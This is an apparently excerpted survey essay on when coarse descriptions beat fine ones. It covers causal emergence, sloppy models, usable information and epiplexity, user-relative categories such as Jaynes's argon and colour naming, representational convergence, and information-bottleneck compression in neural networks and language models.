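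Hoel explains the gain by analogy with a noisy communication channel. A sender who uses only a few signals that the receiver can't confuse may get more information through than one who uses every signal equally often.

### Same system, different interventions

The two figures for the eight-state chain come from different experiments. In the detailed chain, the experimenter sets the chain to each state with probability 1/8. In the merged chain, the experimenter sets it to the large class half the time, which gives each of the seven states in that class a probability of 1/14 and the eighth state a probability of 1/2.

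If the experimenter uses these second probabilities in the detailed chain, knowing which state was set reduces the uncertainty about the next state from 2.40 bits to an average of 1.40. This reduction is exactly 1 bit, so the gain from merging disappears. The detailed states determine the merged ones, so by the data processing inequality, the merged chain can never carry more information than the detailed chain under the same interventions.

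Hoel accepts that merging "warps" the distribution of interventions. The dispute is about whether using a uniform distribution at each level is justified. Hoel compares using one to running a randomised trial, which separates a treatment's effect from how common the treatment is. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, reply that the analyst chooses the uniform distribution and the system may never behave that way. A channel's capacity is what an ideal sender could achieve, which may be more than any actual sender does.

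They also show that maximising effective information can merge states with different effects. In one three-state example, state 1 is twice as likely as state 2 to lead to state 3, yet merging states 1 and 2 raises the effective information from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits. An instruction to set the merged state is then ambiguous because it doesn't specify state 1 or state 2, just as "raise total cholesterol" doesn't specify LDL or HDL.

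Whether the coarse model is better can also depend on how often someone observes the system. In another of their examples, states 1 and 2 each lead to state 3 half the time, and state 3 always leads back to state 1 or 2. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the effective information over one step from 0.28 to 0.31 bits, but lowers it over two steps from 0.052 to 0.049 bits. The chain is lumpable, so the merged model makes correct forecasts for its own classes in both cases.

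### What Causal Emergence 2.0 changes

*Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces effective information with a score that combines *determinism*, which is high when each state leads reliably to one next state, and *specificity*, which is high when different states lead to different next states. Their sum minus 1 is the effective information as a share of its maximum, log₂ n. The eight-state chain scores 0.54/3 = 0.18, and the merged chain scores 1. Hoel also follows a series of mergers rather than looking for a single best level. He discards mergers that misdescribe how the system changes, then credits each remaining level with the increase it adds.

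This version no longer needs different interventions at each level. With the merged chain's interventions, the detailed chain scores 1/3 and the merged chain still scores 1. In the example that depended on timing, the merged version now scores higher over both one and two steps. Discarding inconsistent mergers should also exclude the more ambiguous ones.

But the claim has become weaker. With the same interventions, both versions of the eight-state chain carry exactly 1 bit. The score triples because the maximum falls from 3 bits to 1. Hoel's own test case is similar, with two groups of four states in which each state moves at random within its group. Effective information is 1 bit before and after merging each group into one state, so there is no emergence under the old theory, but the new score rises from 1/3 to 1. The merged model uses its states more efficiently but gives no more control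 over what happens next.

That efficiency is useful to an engineer who has only two switches and wants each to have a reliable effect. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, define emergence in a similarly modest way, as the improvement of a chosen property under a chosen coarse-graining. They give two examples in which a network of 450 nodes becomes one of nine communities. Three measures of how well connected the network is all rise in one example and fall in the other.

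### When data are scarce

A model *overfits* when it treats chance features of its data as lasting patterns. Suppose 45 per cent of one variety of seed germinates and 55 per cent of another. A gardener who doesn't know these figures sows equal numbers of each and estimates the two rates. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points.

| Seeds of each variety | Separate estimates | One merged estimate | Partly merged |
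|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.7 | 12.2 | 12.0 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 3.3 |

With ten seeds of each, merging the varieties gives better estimates even though they differ, because the merged estimate uses twice as much data. With 200 of each, merging gives worse estimates, because ignoring the difference adds more error than the extra data removes.

In the last column, the gardener keeps the distinction but uses only part of the observed difference: 17 per cent with ten seeds, 50 per cent with 50, and 80 per cent with 200. This does better than either of the other methods at every sample size, but it requires knowing beforehand roughly how much varieties differ. Dropping the distinction is therefore a good rule for a gardener without that knowledge, though one who has it would lose a little accuracy by doing so.

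In models with many parameters, data often determine only a few combinations of them precisely. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances, which decay at rates of 1.1 and 0.9 per hour. Replacing both rates with 1 changes the predicted amount remaining by at most 0.27 per cent of the starting amount. Raising both original rates by 0.1 instead changes it by up to 3.5 per cent. Each rate moves by 0.1 in both cases, but detecting the first change would take more than a hundred times as many measurements as detecting the second.

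Models with this property are called *sloppy*. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues found the same pattern in physics and in models from many other sciences, where a few combinations of parameters are important and many hardly matter. They argue that this is why simple large-scale theories work. For example, after a particle has made many random hops, the probabilities for its position depend almost entirely on the mean and variance of the hops, however many parameters describe a single hop.

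*Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to find the simpler model. It measures the distance between two parameter settings by how easily one could tell their predictions apart using data. By this measure, the set of possible predictions is long in a few directions and very thin in the rest. Moving to the edge of a thin direction, where for example a parameter becomes zero or infinite, removes a parameter and changes the predictions very little.

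*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (Mattingly et al., 2017) derives a preference for simple models from the amount of data. It chooses the prior that maximises the information an experiment is expected to give about the parameters. This is the same calculation as finding the capacity of a channel, with the parameter values as inputs, and the best prior again often puts weight on only a few of them. For one flip of a coin of unknown bias, it gives equal weight to "always heads" and "always tails" and none to anything between. The flip then provides 1 bit of information about the bias, compared with 0.28 bits if every bias is equally likely. For two flips, the best prior also includes a fair coin, with a weight of 2/17. When the data constrain many parameters poorly, the best prior puts its weight on the edges of the model, which are simpler models.

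As a statement of belief, this prior is absurd, because after a single head it implies that the coin will always land heads. It is more useful as a guide to how many alternatives an experiment can distinguish. Like effective information, it describes the best case over all possible inputs, which may not match the biases of real coins.

### Does compression imply generalisation?

A model with a short description is less likely to fit its data by luck. If we fix a code for describing models before seeing any data, at most 2ᵏ models have descriptions of k bits or fewer. A model with error rate e gets every one of m independent examples right with probability (1 − e)ᵐ, so the chance that any of these short models with an error rate of at least e does so is at most 2ᵏ(1 − e)ᵐ. If a 100-bit model makes no mistakes on 10,000 examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below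 about 0.7 per cent. For a 10,000-bit model, the same calculation gives a limit of about 50 per cent.

Neural networks can have millions of parameters, so the guarantee is useful only if the trained parameters have a much shorter description than their number suggests. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate the length of this description from the training process. They divide the training data into blocks and encode the labels in each block using a network trained on the earlier blocks. The *prequential regret* is the number of extra bits this takes compared with encoding all the labels using the final network. They prove that, under a condition they can't check directly, the average regret is at least the description length of the trained parameters.

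Across 540 networks trained to classify small photographs, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between test error and training error, compared with 0.08 for an earlier estimate of the information in the parameters. The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each block of data is new to the network that encodes it. The regret therefore partly measures failure on new data, which is what it is supposed to predict.

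Yang and colleagues also derive upper limits on the test error, but these don't rule out even an error rate of 100 per cent. Their description of a network includes a list of the training examples, and a description that long could specify a model that gets every training example right and every test example wrong. The older argument shows that a short enough description implies good performance on new data, but this analysis doesn't establish that trained networks have such descriptions.

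A short description is also not the same as a coarse partition. A one-line formula can give different forecasts for millions of different inputs.

### When computation is scarce

Someone may have all the relevant data and still be unable to use it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start with a set V of forecasting rules that an observer can use. They define

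H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of log₂ [1/f(y|x)] for any rule f in V

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f(y|x) is the probability that the rule assigns to y given x, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average penalty without using x. The second quantity above is the *usable information*, which equals the mutual information if V contains every possible rule.

Suppose X is two fair coin flips and Y records whether they differ. The mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit. An observer who can only add up weighted inputs and convert the total into a probability can do no better than a forecast of 50 per cent, so the usable information for this observer is zero. If someone else supplies a summary that records only whether the flips differ, the same observer can extract the full bit. The summary merges four inputs into two classes, but the mutual information with Y stays at 1 bit.

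Xu and colleagues point out that decrypting a message helps in the same way. They also show that when V is simple enough, a limited sample gives a reliable estimate of the usable information. Ordinary mutual information is much harder to estimate when the data have many dimensions.

The benefit depends on someone doing the extra calculation. If the observer could compare the two flips without help, V would already include rules that do so. A summary therefore helps people who receive it from someone with more computing power, or who compute it once and use it many times.

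Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, add the length of the observer's model to the calculation. Of all programs P that run within a time limit, they take the one with the smallest value of

|P| + average of log₂ [1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. They call the length of this best program the *epiplexity* of the data, and the second term its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that the observer can learn, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

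A good pseudorandom number generator turns a random seed of k bits into a much longer sequence of n bits. The sequence has only k bits of ordinary entropy, but for an observer without the computing power to recover the seed, it has nearly n bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

Finzi and colleagues' experiments with *cellular automata* bear most directly on coarse models. Each cell in a row is on or off, and its next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours, so a table with eight entries describes each rule completely. They trained neural networks to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The networks soon learned rule 15, which produces a simple repeating pattern, and made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. With more training, they kept improving on rule 54, which produces small patterns that travel along the row and interact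 when they collide.

In a further test with rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly and others worked through the intermediate steps. With limited computing power, direct prediction worked better, and estimated epiplexity rose as computing power increased. Finzi and colleagues think these networks were learning more and more kinds of travelling pattern. Above a certain amount of computing power, working step by step suddenly became better and estimated epiplexity fell sharply, probably because the step-by-step networks had learned the simple rule.

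If that explanation is right, the model based on travelling patterns was longer than the exact rule but had the advantage of taking less work to run. High epiplexity does not guarantee that the structure a network learns will help with a particular task.

### How long the advantage lasts

A coarse model's advantage under limited data or computation can disappear as those limits ease. The gardener should stop merging the varieties once there are about 50 seeds of each, and the networks predicting rule 54 did better with the exact rule once they had enough computation to run it. Anyone who uses a coarse model for either reason should therefore keep the detailed data if possible. Two people studying the same system for the same purpose may also need different partitions because one has more data or a faster computer.

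## Are the right distinctions fixed by the world or by the user?

If the best partition depends on how much data and computing power someone has, it may depend on other things about that person too. One extreme view is that categories are human conveniences, and a different user could divide the world differently without being wrong. The opposite extreme is that the world has natural divisions that any capable observer will find. Most writers hold views between these and disagree about how much the user can still decide once the facts are known.

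### Two kinds of argon

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued that the right distinctions depend on the user even in thermodynamics. The entropy of a macrostate measures how many microstates belong to it, so it depends on which variables define the macrostate. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) imagines that argon comes in two kinds, A1 and A2, which behave identically in every experiment anyone can do today. Each kind fills one side of a container, at the same temperature and pressure, and someone removes the wall between them. A physicist today would say that two samples of the same gas have mixed and that the entropy has not changed.

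In the next century, someone discovers "Whifnium", an element that A2 can pass through and A1 cannot. For n moles of gas, of which a fraction f is A1, physicists now say that mixing raises the entropy by

ΔS = −nR [f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)]

where R is the gas constant. For equal amounts this comes to one bit per molecule, the information about which kind each molecule is.

The molecules may follow the same paths as before, but the new entropy has practical consequences. A2 passes through a Whifnium piston, while A1 pushes against it and expands into the whole container. With one mole of gas in total at 300 kelvin, this expansion can do about 860 joules of work. A piston made of a second element, which lets only A1 through, would provide another 860 joules. To a physicist who did not know about the two kinds, heat would seem to turn entirely into work with no other change, which the second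 law of thermodynamics forbids. Jaynes advises anyone who sees such a violation to look for a variable they have overlooked.

The older physicist is still right about every experiment that uses the older equipment. Jaynes concludes that both entropies are correct, each for its own set of variables. He also expects no final set of variables, because A2 might turn out to be two gases that a third new element could separate. On the thermodynamic puzzle, Dieks (2018) reports a near-consensus in *The Gibbs Paradox and Particle Individuality* that the entropy of mixing depends on whether anyone can separate the gases.

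Jaynes's example supports a narrower claim than his description of entropy as "anthropomorphic" suggests. The physicist can choose whether to use the Whifnium piston, but can't choose which kind of argon passes through it. The extra work comes from having the piston, so someone who merely learned that there are two kinds of argon would get no extra work.

### When the chosen variables fail

In *What Is a Macrostate?*, Shalizi and Moore object to treating entropy as mere ignorance, because an ice cube melts regardless of how much anyone knows about it. In their account, the observer chooses which quantities to measure and predict, and the system's dynamics determine whether those quantities are enough for prediction. They take the right macrostates to be the predictive states of the measured series.

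Sometimes the observer has to add a distinction. To predict the next position of a ball rolling at a steady speed, an observer needs its velocity or previous position as well as its present position. An iron magnet's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields it was exposed to earlier. A physicist can either keep that history or measure the current magnetisation, which makes the history unnecessary.

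In other cases the observer should drop a distinction. Some liquid crystals consist of rod-shaped molecules whose two ends are alike. If an instrument records their average direction as an arrow, which way the arrow points is random, and a model can merge each arrow with its opposite without losing useful information. Which distinctions are useful also depends on the time between observations. For a fixed quantity of gas, pressure and energy readings taken a year apart don't help to predict one another, so Shalizi and Moore see no point in making predictions from them.

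The observer's first choice still affects the result. A physicist who wants the density at each point in a fluid needs a much finer partition than one who wants only the total mass and energy. Shalizi and Moore say the two descriptions coexist because they answer different questions. In their view, physics determines the right macrostates for each question, but not which question to ask.

They do offer one way to compare levels, *predictive efficiency*, which is the share of the stored information that helps to predict the future (E/C in the earlier notation). For a cubic centimetre of argon with its temperature, pressure and number of molecules fixed, the fluctuating energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits, of which 28.9 help to predict its value a millisecond later, an efficiency of 87 per cent. A full description of the molecules takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits and has an efficiency of only about 50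 per cent, even for predictions a nanosecond ahead. But efficiency can't replace the user's choice of question, because a variable can be efficient without being of interest to anyone. A switch that alternates between two positions, for example, has an efficiency of 100 per cent.

Shalizi and Moore admit that they can't explain why temperature is a good variable for almost every material, while the direction of the molecules is useful for only a few. A variable that suits so many questions doesn't seem to be a product of any one user's interests.

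### Several patterns in the same data

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether beliefs are real or only a convenient way to describe behaviour. He argued that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His answer applies to coarse descriptions in general.

Dennett's example is a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars, with some dots flipped at random. A sender can describe the bars in a few bits and then list the exceptions. If 1 per cent of the dots are flipped, the exceptions take about 73 bits. At 25 per cent they take about 730, which is still fewer than the 900 needed to send every dot. At 50 per cent they take all 900, so by Dennett's standard there is no longer a pattern.

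Many descriptions can pass this test for the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who has found further structure in what Jones treats as noise. At even odds, with the best staking plan, a bettor's money grows by 1 − H(e) doublings per bet, where e is the error rate. If Jones is wrong 25 per cent of the time and Brown 5 per cent, the growth rates are 0.19 for Jones and 0.71 for Brown. But if Jones can place four bets in the time Brown takes to calculate one, Jones's money grows faster. Dennett sees no need to say that only one of them has found the real pattern.

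The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that Dennett considers a single sequence, but that the random process behind it has a minimal model with all the available predictive power. This model, the ε-machine, is unique. Jones and Brown can both be right because each accepts some errors. If both wanted to predict as well as the past allows, with as little memory as possible, they would have to use the same model.

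### Are dolphins fish?

Writers on the website LessWrong have had much the same argument about words. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Fallacies of Compression*, starts from the need to leave things out. A road map at a scale of a million to one can't show two leaves lying a centimetre apart on a pavement, and nobody would want it to. On paper they would be a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre apart. Yudkowsky warns that a person who uses one word for two things may forget that there are two.

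Yudkowsky's *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008) uses the example of an old list of fish that includes dolphins. Yudkowsky rejects the defence that a list is just a list and so can't be wrong. He argues that people who group things usually suspect the members have something in common, and that they can be mistaken. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a category that includes dolphins is not an error, because people draw boundaries for their own purposes.

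Zack Davis has tried to reconcile the two views, and a small calculation shows how. It sorts four equally likely animals into two groups. The table shows how many bits of information each way of sorting them provides about two questions.

| Grouping | Does it live in water? | Does it breathe air? |
|---|---|---|
| Salmon, shark, dolphin / cow | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Salmon, shark / dolphin, cow | 0.31 | 1.00 |
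| Salmon, cow / shark, dolphin | 0.31 | 0 |

A sailor may prefer the first grouping and a vet the second. Neither has a reason to choose the third, because the first is better for answering both questions. Users decide which questions matter, but how useful each grouping is for answering them depends on the animals.

Air-breathing also goes together with warm blood and milk, so the second grouping helps with questions nobody has asked yet. Davis (2021), in *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, says the concept "dolphin" works because dolphins have so much in common that a few observations support predictions about the rest. A category based on one or two traits lacks this advantage and can mislead. In an example of Alexander's, someone coins a word for grey animals with large ears, observes that elephants fit it and are huge, and concludes that mice, which also fit, are larger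 than bears. A critic of Davis replied that the same word could be useful to an ecologist if a new predator saw grey poorly and its prey needed large ears to hear it coming.

Counting shared traits can't settle which traits should matter. In Satosi Watanabe's *ugly duckling theorem*, every subset of a set of n objects counts as a trait. Any two of the objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ traits, so a salmon has as much in common with a cow as with a shark. One pair can be more similar than another only if some traits count for more than others. Natural latents are one attempt to derive which traits matter from the structure of the world, but they still depend on how someone divides the world into pieces.

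### Colour words

Colour is a good test, because light varies continuously and languages divide it differently. *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) compared the colour vocabularies of 111 languages with the information bottleneck's limit on efficiency. Most of the data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages named 330 coloured chips. In the model, a speaker chooses a word for a colour, and a listener uses the word to estimate that colour. An efficient vocabulary gives the listener as much information as possible about the colour for the number of bits the words carry about the speaker's meaning.

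The languages fell short of the limit by only about 0.18 bits on average. They lay at different points along the curve because some have a few broad terms and others have many narrow ones. As the trade-off constant β rises, the best vocabulary gains categories in much the same order that linguists had proposed for the history of colour terms.

The result shows that colour vocabularies are far from arbitrary, but the limit depends on people as well as on light. The model measures distances between colours by how different they look to people. A bird with four types of colour receptor would face a different limit. Zaslavsky and colleagues also used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to refer to each colour.

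Needs differ between communities as well. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) inferred from 130 languages how often speakers need to refer to each colour. The need was up to 30 times as high for some colours as for others, and it was highest for the colours of salient objects such as ripe fruit. Differences between languages partly followed geography and local plants and animals. The method assumes that vocabularies are efficient, so it can't confirm that they are, but the link to fruit and geography is separate evidence that speakers' needs matter.

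### Human categories and language models

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) compared language models with people on 1,049 items from 1970s psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as birds and furniture. When they clustered each model's internal vectors for the items, the clusters matched the human categories much better than chance. But the vectors were poor at reproducing finer judgements, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

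Shani and colleagues then scored both sets of categories by adding the information stored to the spread of the vectors within each category. The models' clusters scored better. The researchers conclude that models compress more aggressively, while human categories keep richer detail that helps people in varied situations.

The second conclusion is weaker than the first. The clustering method looks for groups with little spread among a model's own vectors, and the score also favors low spread, so human categories were likely to score worse. The comparison doesn't show how efficient human categories are for human purposes. The agreement on broad categories isn't independent either, because the models learned from text written by people who already used those categories.

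### Do networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are converging on one statistical model of reality. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wide range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than the weaker ones did.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, then did the same for the captions with a language model and counted the overlap. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest score was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.01 expected by chance. The researchers leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise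 or a real difference.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common similarity scores rise with network size even without real agreement. After they corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled data, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that this agreement also falls substantially when the sample grows from about a thousand items to millions. A picture of a terrier may have only a few other dogs as possible neighbours in a small sample, but two networks must agree on much finer distinctions to choose the same ten neighbours from a very large one.

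*Social-JEPA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for networks that saw the same surroundings from different viewpoints. Each network was trained separately to predict its own internal representation of one part of the input from another part. A linear map fitted to paired views could then approximately translate one network's representation into the other's, even when the views shared almost no pixels. Using one network's representations to guide another's training cut the training needed to reach 85 per cent accuracy from 150 passes through the data to 35.

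Zhang and colleagues explain the linear map partly by a symmetry. If a network predicts perfectly, you can apply any invertible linear map to its representation, adjust the predictor to match, and still get perfect predictions. The same is true of invertible non-linear maps if the predictor is flexible enough, so the symmetry can't explain why separate networks end up linearly related. The networks' shared architecture, training method and environment may be responsible.

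### Shared world or shared data?

A vision network and a language model could agree simply because both learned from records of what people pay attention to. People photograph things that interest them, mostly objects between a few centimetres and a few hundred metres across, and write captions about what they notice. Zhang and colleagues' networks learned without captions, but their training data still showed the same objects at the same scale.

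If systems that share neither human records nor human scale drew the same distinctions, that would be evidence that the world fixes them. An example would be if a network trained only on the motions of simulated molecules learned to represent temperature without being set up to look for large-scale quantities. Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network for magnets provides partial evidence, since it found the accepted large-scale variables from samples alone, but they had trained it to keep information about distant regions.

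If the categories changed with the user's task while the world stayed the same, that would support the view that the user fixes them. Researchers could test this by training identical networks on the same recordings for different tasks, or by comparing the colour words of communities that live in similar surroundings but do different work. If only the fine distinctions changed with the task, that would suggest that the user fixes those and the world fixes the coarse ones. The tests of network convergence are some evidence for this split, since agreement was stronger on coarse distinctions than on fine ones, but they did not vary the task while holding the data fixed.

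## Do trained networks discard what their task does not need?

Suppose a neural network learns to tell cats from dogs. The colour of the sofa behind the animal doesn't affect the answer, so the network could treat two photographs that differ only in that colour as the same. If training always removed such details, networks would end up with something close to the minimal sufficient statistic of their inputs, even without being explicitly trained to find it. Researchers have argued about whether this happens since 2017. They have good evidence that training moves inputs with the same answer closer together inside a network, but much weaker evidence that it erases the differences between them.

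### Fitting first, compressing later

A network passes its input X through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into a new list, T. By the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about the input, or about the correct label Y, than the layer before it. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked how much information each layer held about the input, I(X;T), and about the label, I(T;Y), during training.

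The inputs in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's experiments were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 bits, where each bit stood for a point on a sphere. Each pattern had a yes-or-no label that stayed the same when the sphere was rotated. This symmetry sorts the patterns into 64 classes, and a network could merge the patterns within each class without losing any information about the label. The networks used the activation function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To estimate the information in a layer, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each unit's output fell into.

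The layers gained information about the label during the first few hundred passes through the training data. Over thousands of further passes, they lost information about the input while mostly keeping or gaining information about the label. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to noise. Training adjusts a network using small random batches of examples, and once the errors are small, the adjustments are mostly random and could erase details that don't affect the answer. They believed this compression was largely why the networks didn't overfit. But in networks trained on only 5 per cent of the patterns, it also removed information about the label.

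### The role of the activation function

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), Saxe, Bansal and colleagues disputed each part of this account. Networks with the common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, did not compress but still generalised well. Tanh networks compressed even when every adjustment used the whole training set, which removes the noise from random batches.

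Tanh can produce this effect as weights grow. Suppose a unit receives 1 for one input and 2 for another. Its outputs are 0.762 and 0.964, which fall into different bins. If training doubles the unit's weights, the unit receives 2 and 4 instead, and its outputs become 0.964 and 0.999. Both are now in the top bin, so the measured information falls, although the two outputs still differ.

Saxe and colleagues found that when only part of the input mattered for the task, the networks lost information about the rest, even if their total information about the input kept rising. The loss happened while the networks were learning the task, not in a separate phase afterwards.

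### Clustering without loss

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg et al., 2018) showed that the true mutual information between input and layer, I(X;T), could not have fallen in the original experiment. Different inputs almost always produce different values in a tanh layer, so the exact values identify the input. I(X;T) therefore equals the entropy of the input throughout training, which is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely patterns. For continuous inputs, it is infinite. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the measurement with very small bins, the estimates approached 12 bits.

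To find out what the coarser bins had measured, they added a little random noise to every unit, which makes nearby values actually hard to tell apart. The noise hardly affected performance. Networks with and without it made about 50 errors on 10,000 images of handwritten digits.

In one of their examples, a single noisy unit receives −3, −1, 1 or 3 and has to distinguish 3 from the other inputs. The unit's weight starts at zero, so at first all four inputs produce the same output, which provides no information about them. Training spreads the four outputs apart, then pushes the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 back together. If the four inputs are equally likely and the noise is small, the output provides 2 bits about the input while all four outputs are distinct, 1.5 bits once two of those three have merged, and 0.81 bits once all three have. The entropy of the label is also 0.81 bits, so the unit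 has reached the minimal sufficient statistic.

The larger networks behaved similarly, and their information about the input fell when inputs with the same label clustered. But a constraint on the weights that prevented tight clusters removed almost all the compression. Test accuracy was 98 per cent with the constraint and 97 per cent without it. The constraint may have helped for other reasons, but the result shows that a network can generalise well with almost no compression.

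Goldfeld and colleagues took an ordinary network trained on handwritten digits and recorded only whether each unit's value was positive. Even this crude record was different for almost every one of 10,000 images, in every layer. Images of the same digit still moved closer together in the later layers, so the network grouped the images by digit while keeping almost all of them distinguishable.

Some networks have invertible layers, which cannot discard information because their input can be calculated from their internal values. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) cites these networks as evidence against a causal link between compression and generalisation. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) suggests that these networks gradually separate relevant from irrelevant information, so that the final step can ignore the irrelevant part.

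Later results depended heavily on how researchers measured information. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* used other networks to decode the layers and found compression in modern image classifiers with ReLU-type activation functions. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found none in standard image classifiers, even with tanh. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adapted its estimates to the activity in each network and found compression with several activation functions. However, only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation.

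### Changing what counts as compression

Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, recovered the compression phase by replacing I(X;T) with another quantity. For each input feature, they measured how much that feature alone reveals about the network's correct answers and how much all the other features reveal. They then averaged these amounts. The average is low when the answer depends on a combination of features.

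With this measure, networks with five different activation functions all showed a compression phase, whereas the original measure showed one only for tanh. Image classifiers with 20 to 110 layers also compressed, although in the smaller ones the new measure tended to fall throughout training.

But the new measure doesn't count how many distinctions a network drops. Suppose the input is two fair coin flips. If a network outputs whether they differ, neither flip alone gives any information about the output, so the measure is zero. If it outputs the first flip, the measure is half a bit. Both networks merge the four possible inputs into two classes, and both outputs carry 1 bit of information about the input. A fall in the measure is therefore evidence that a network combines features more, which it could do without discarding more information. Westphal and colleagues also still use bins for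 their main results.

### Large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models, which read text as *tokens* (words or parts of words) and learn to predict the next token. They studied three OLMo2 models, with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, whose developers had published checkpoints, or copies saved during training.

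At each token, every layer of the model computes a vector Z. Conklin and colleagues measured how much information Z contains about the preceding text, X, and about the following text, Y. They call the first quantity *complexity* and the second *expressivity*. For both, they used only one to four tokens of text, because most longer sequences occur too rarely to give useful counts.

Ordinary binning would need too much memory for models of this size. Conklin and colleagues instead scale each vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters, and compare it with 100 random directions. They divide a total weight of 1 among these directions, giving more to the closer ones. Averaging the weights over many tokens gives a probability distribution, whose entropy is high when the vectors point in many different directions. Complexity is the entropy for all tokens minus the average entropy for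 tokens with the same X. Expressivity is calculated the same way, with Y in place of X. They then average over layers and divide by the largest possible entropy.

They ran 10,000 samples of web text through each checkpoint. In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity rose early in training. Complexity then fell as the model's prediction error levelled off. Expressivity stayed roughly constant during this period when X and Y were single tokens, but it also fell when they were three or four tokens long. The 32-billion-parameter model also expanded and then compressed. The smallest model completed the expansion, but then its ratio of expressivity to complexity fluctuated and slowly got worse.

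Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. Results from other model families fit this explanation but rule out a fixed size threshold. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained on about 7.5 per cent as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model, compressed better. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model was still expanding late in its training.

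### How close to optimal?

The phases were similar with 50 reference directions and with two other collections of text, so they don't seem to depend on those choices. But the estimator, like the older binning method, measures clustering, so a fall in complexity doesn't show that information has been lost. Two vectors can point in almost the same direction and still differ enough for a later layer to tell them apart. Conklin and colleagues say their numbers are useful for comparing models on the same data but are not estimates of the true entropy.

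They also describe the models as approaching "optimal" compression, which is harder to justify. Calculating the true bottleneck curve for a language model is impractical, so they use the line where expressivity equals complexity and score each model by the ratio of expressivity to complexity. The true curve can lie far below this line. In the earlier example with four inputs, the best summary for β = 3 is optimal but has a ratio of only 0.43, and no summary of those inputs can have a ratio above 0.5.

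The line is an upper limit only if Z depends on the text through X alone, which is false when X is just the current token, because the vector also depends on earlier words. With longer sequences, the ratio moves towards 1 for a reason unrelated to compression. If every four-token sequence occurred only once, each group of tokens with the same X or the same Y would contain a single vector, and the two estimates would be equal for any model. Conklin and colleagues warn that their four-token estimates are unreliable, and they use three tokens to compare models of different sizes.

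### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table shows rank correlations with the average benchmark score, with complexity and expressivity measured on single tokens.

| Property of the model | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
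| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

*Preference information* measures how much a model's vectors reveal about which of two answers human raters preferred. It had the strongest correlation, but the preferred answers in the data were often the more correct or relevant ones. A model that recognises correct answers would probably do well on both this measure and the benchmarks.

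On the instruction-following benchmark alone, the correlation was only 0.07 for the compression ratio and 0.39 for preference information. Conklin explains in *I am, myself, a lossy compression* that training on human preferences changes the relevance variable from the text that comes next to the answer that people prefer. Llama models with this further training did have more preference information, but the results for Gemma models were mixed.

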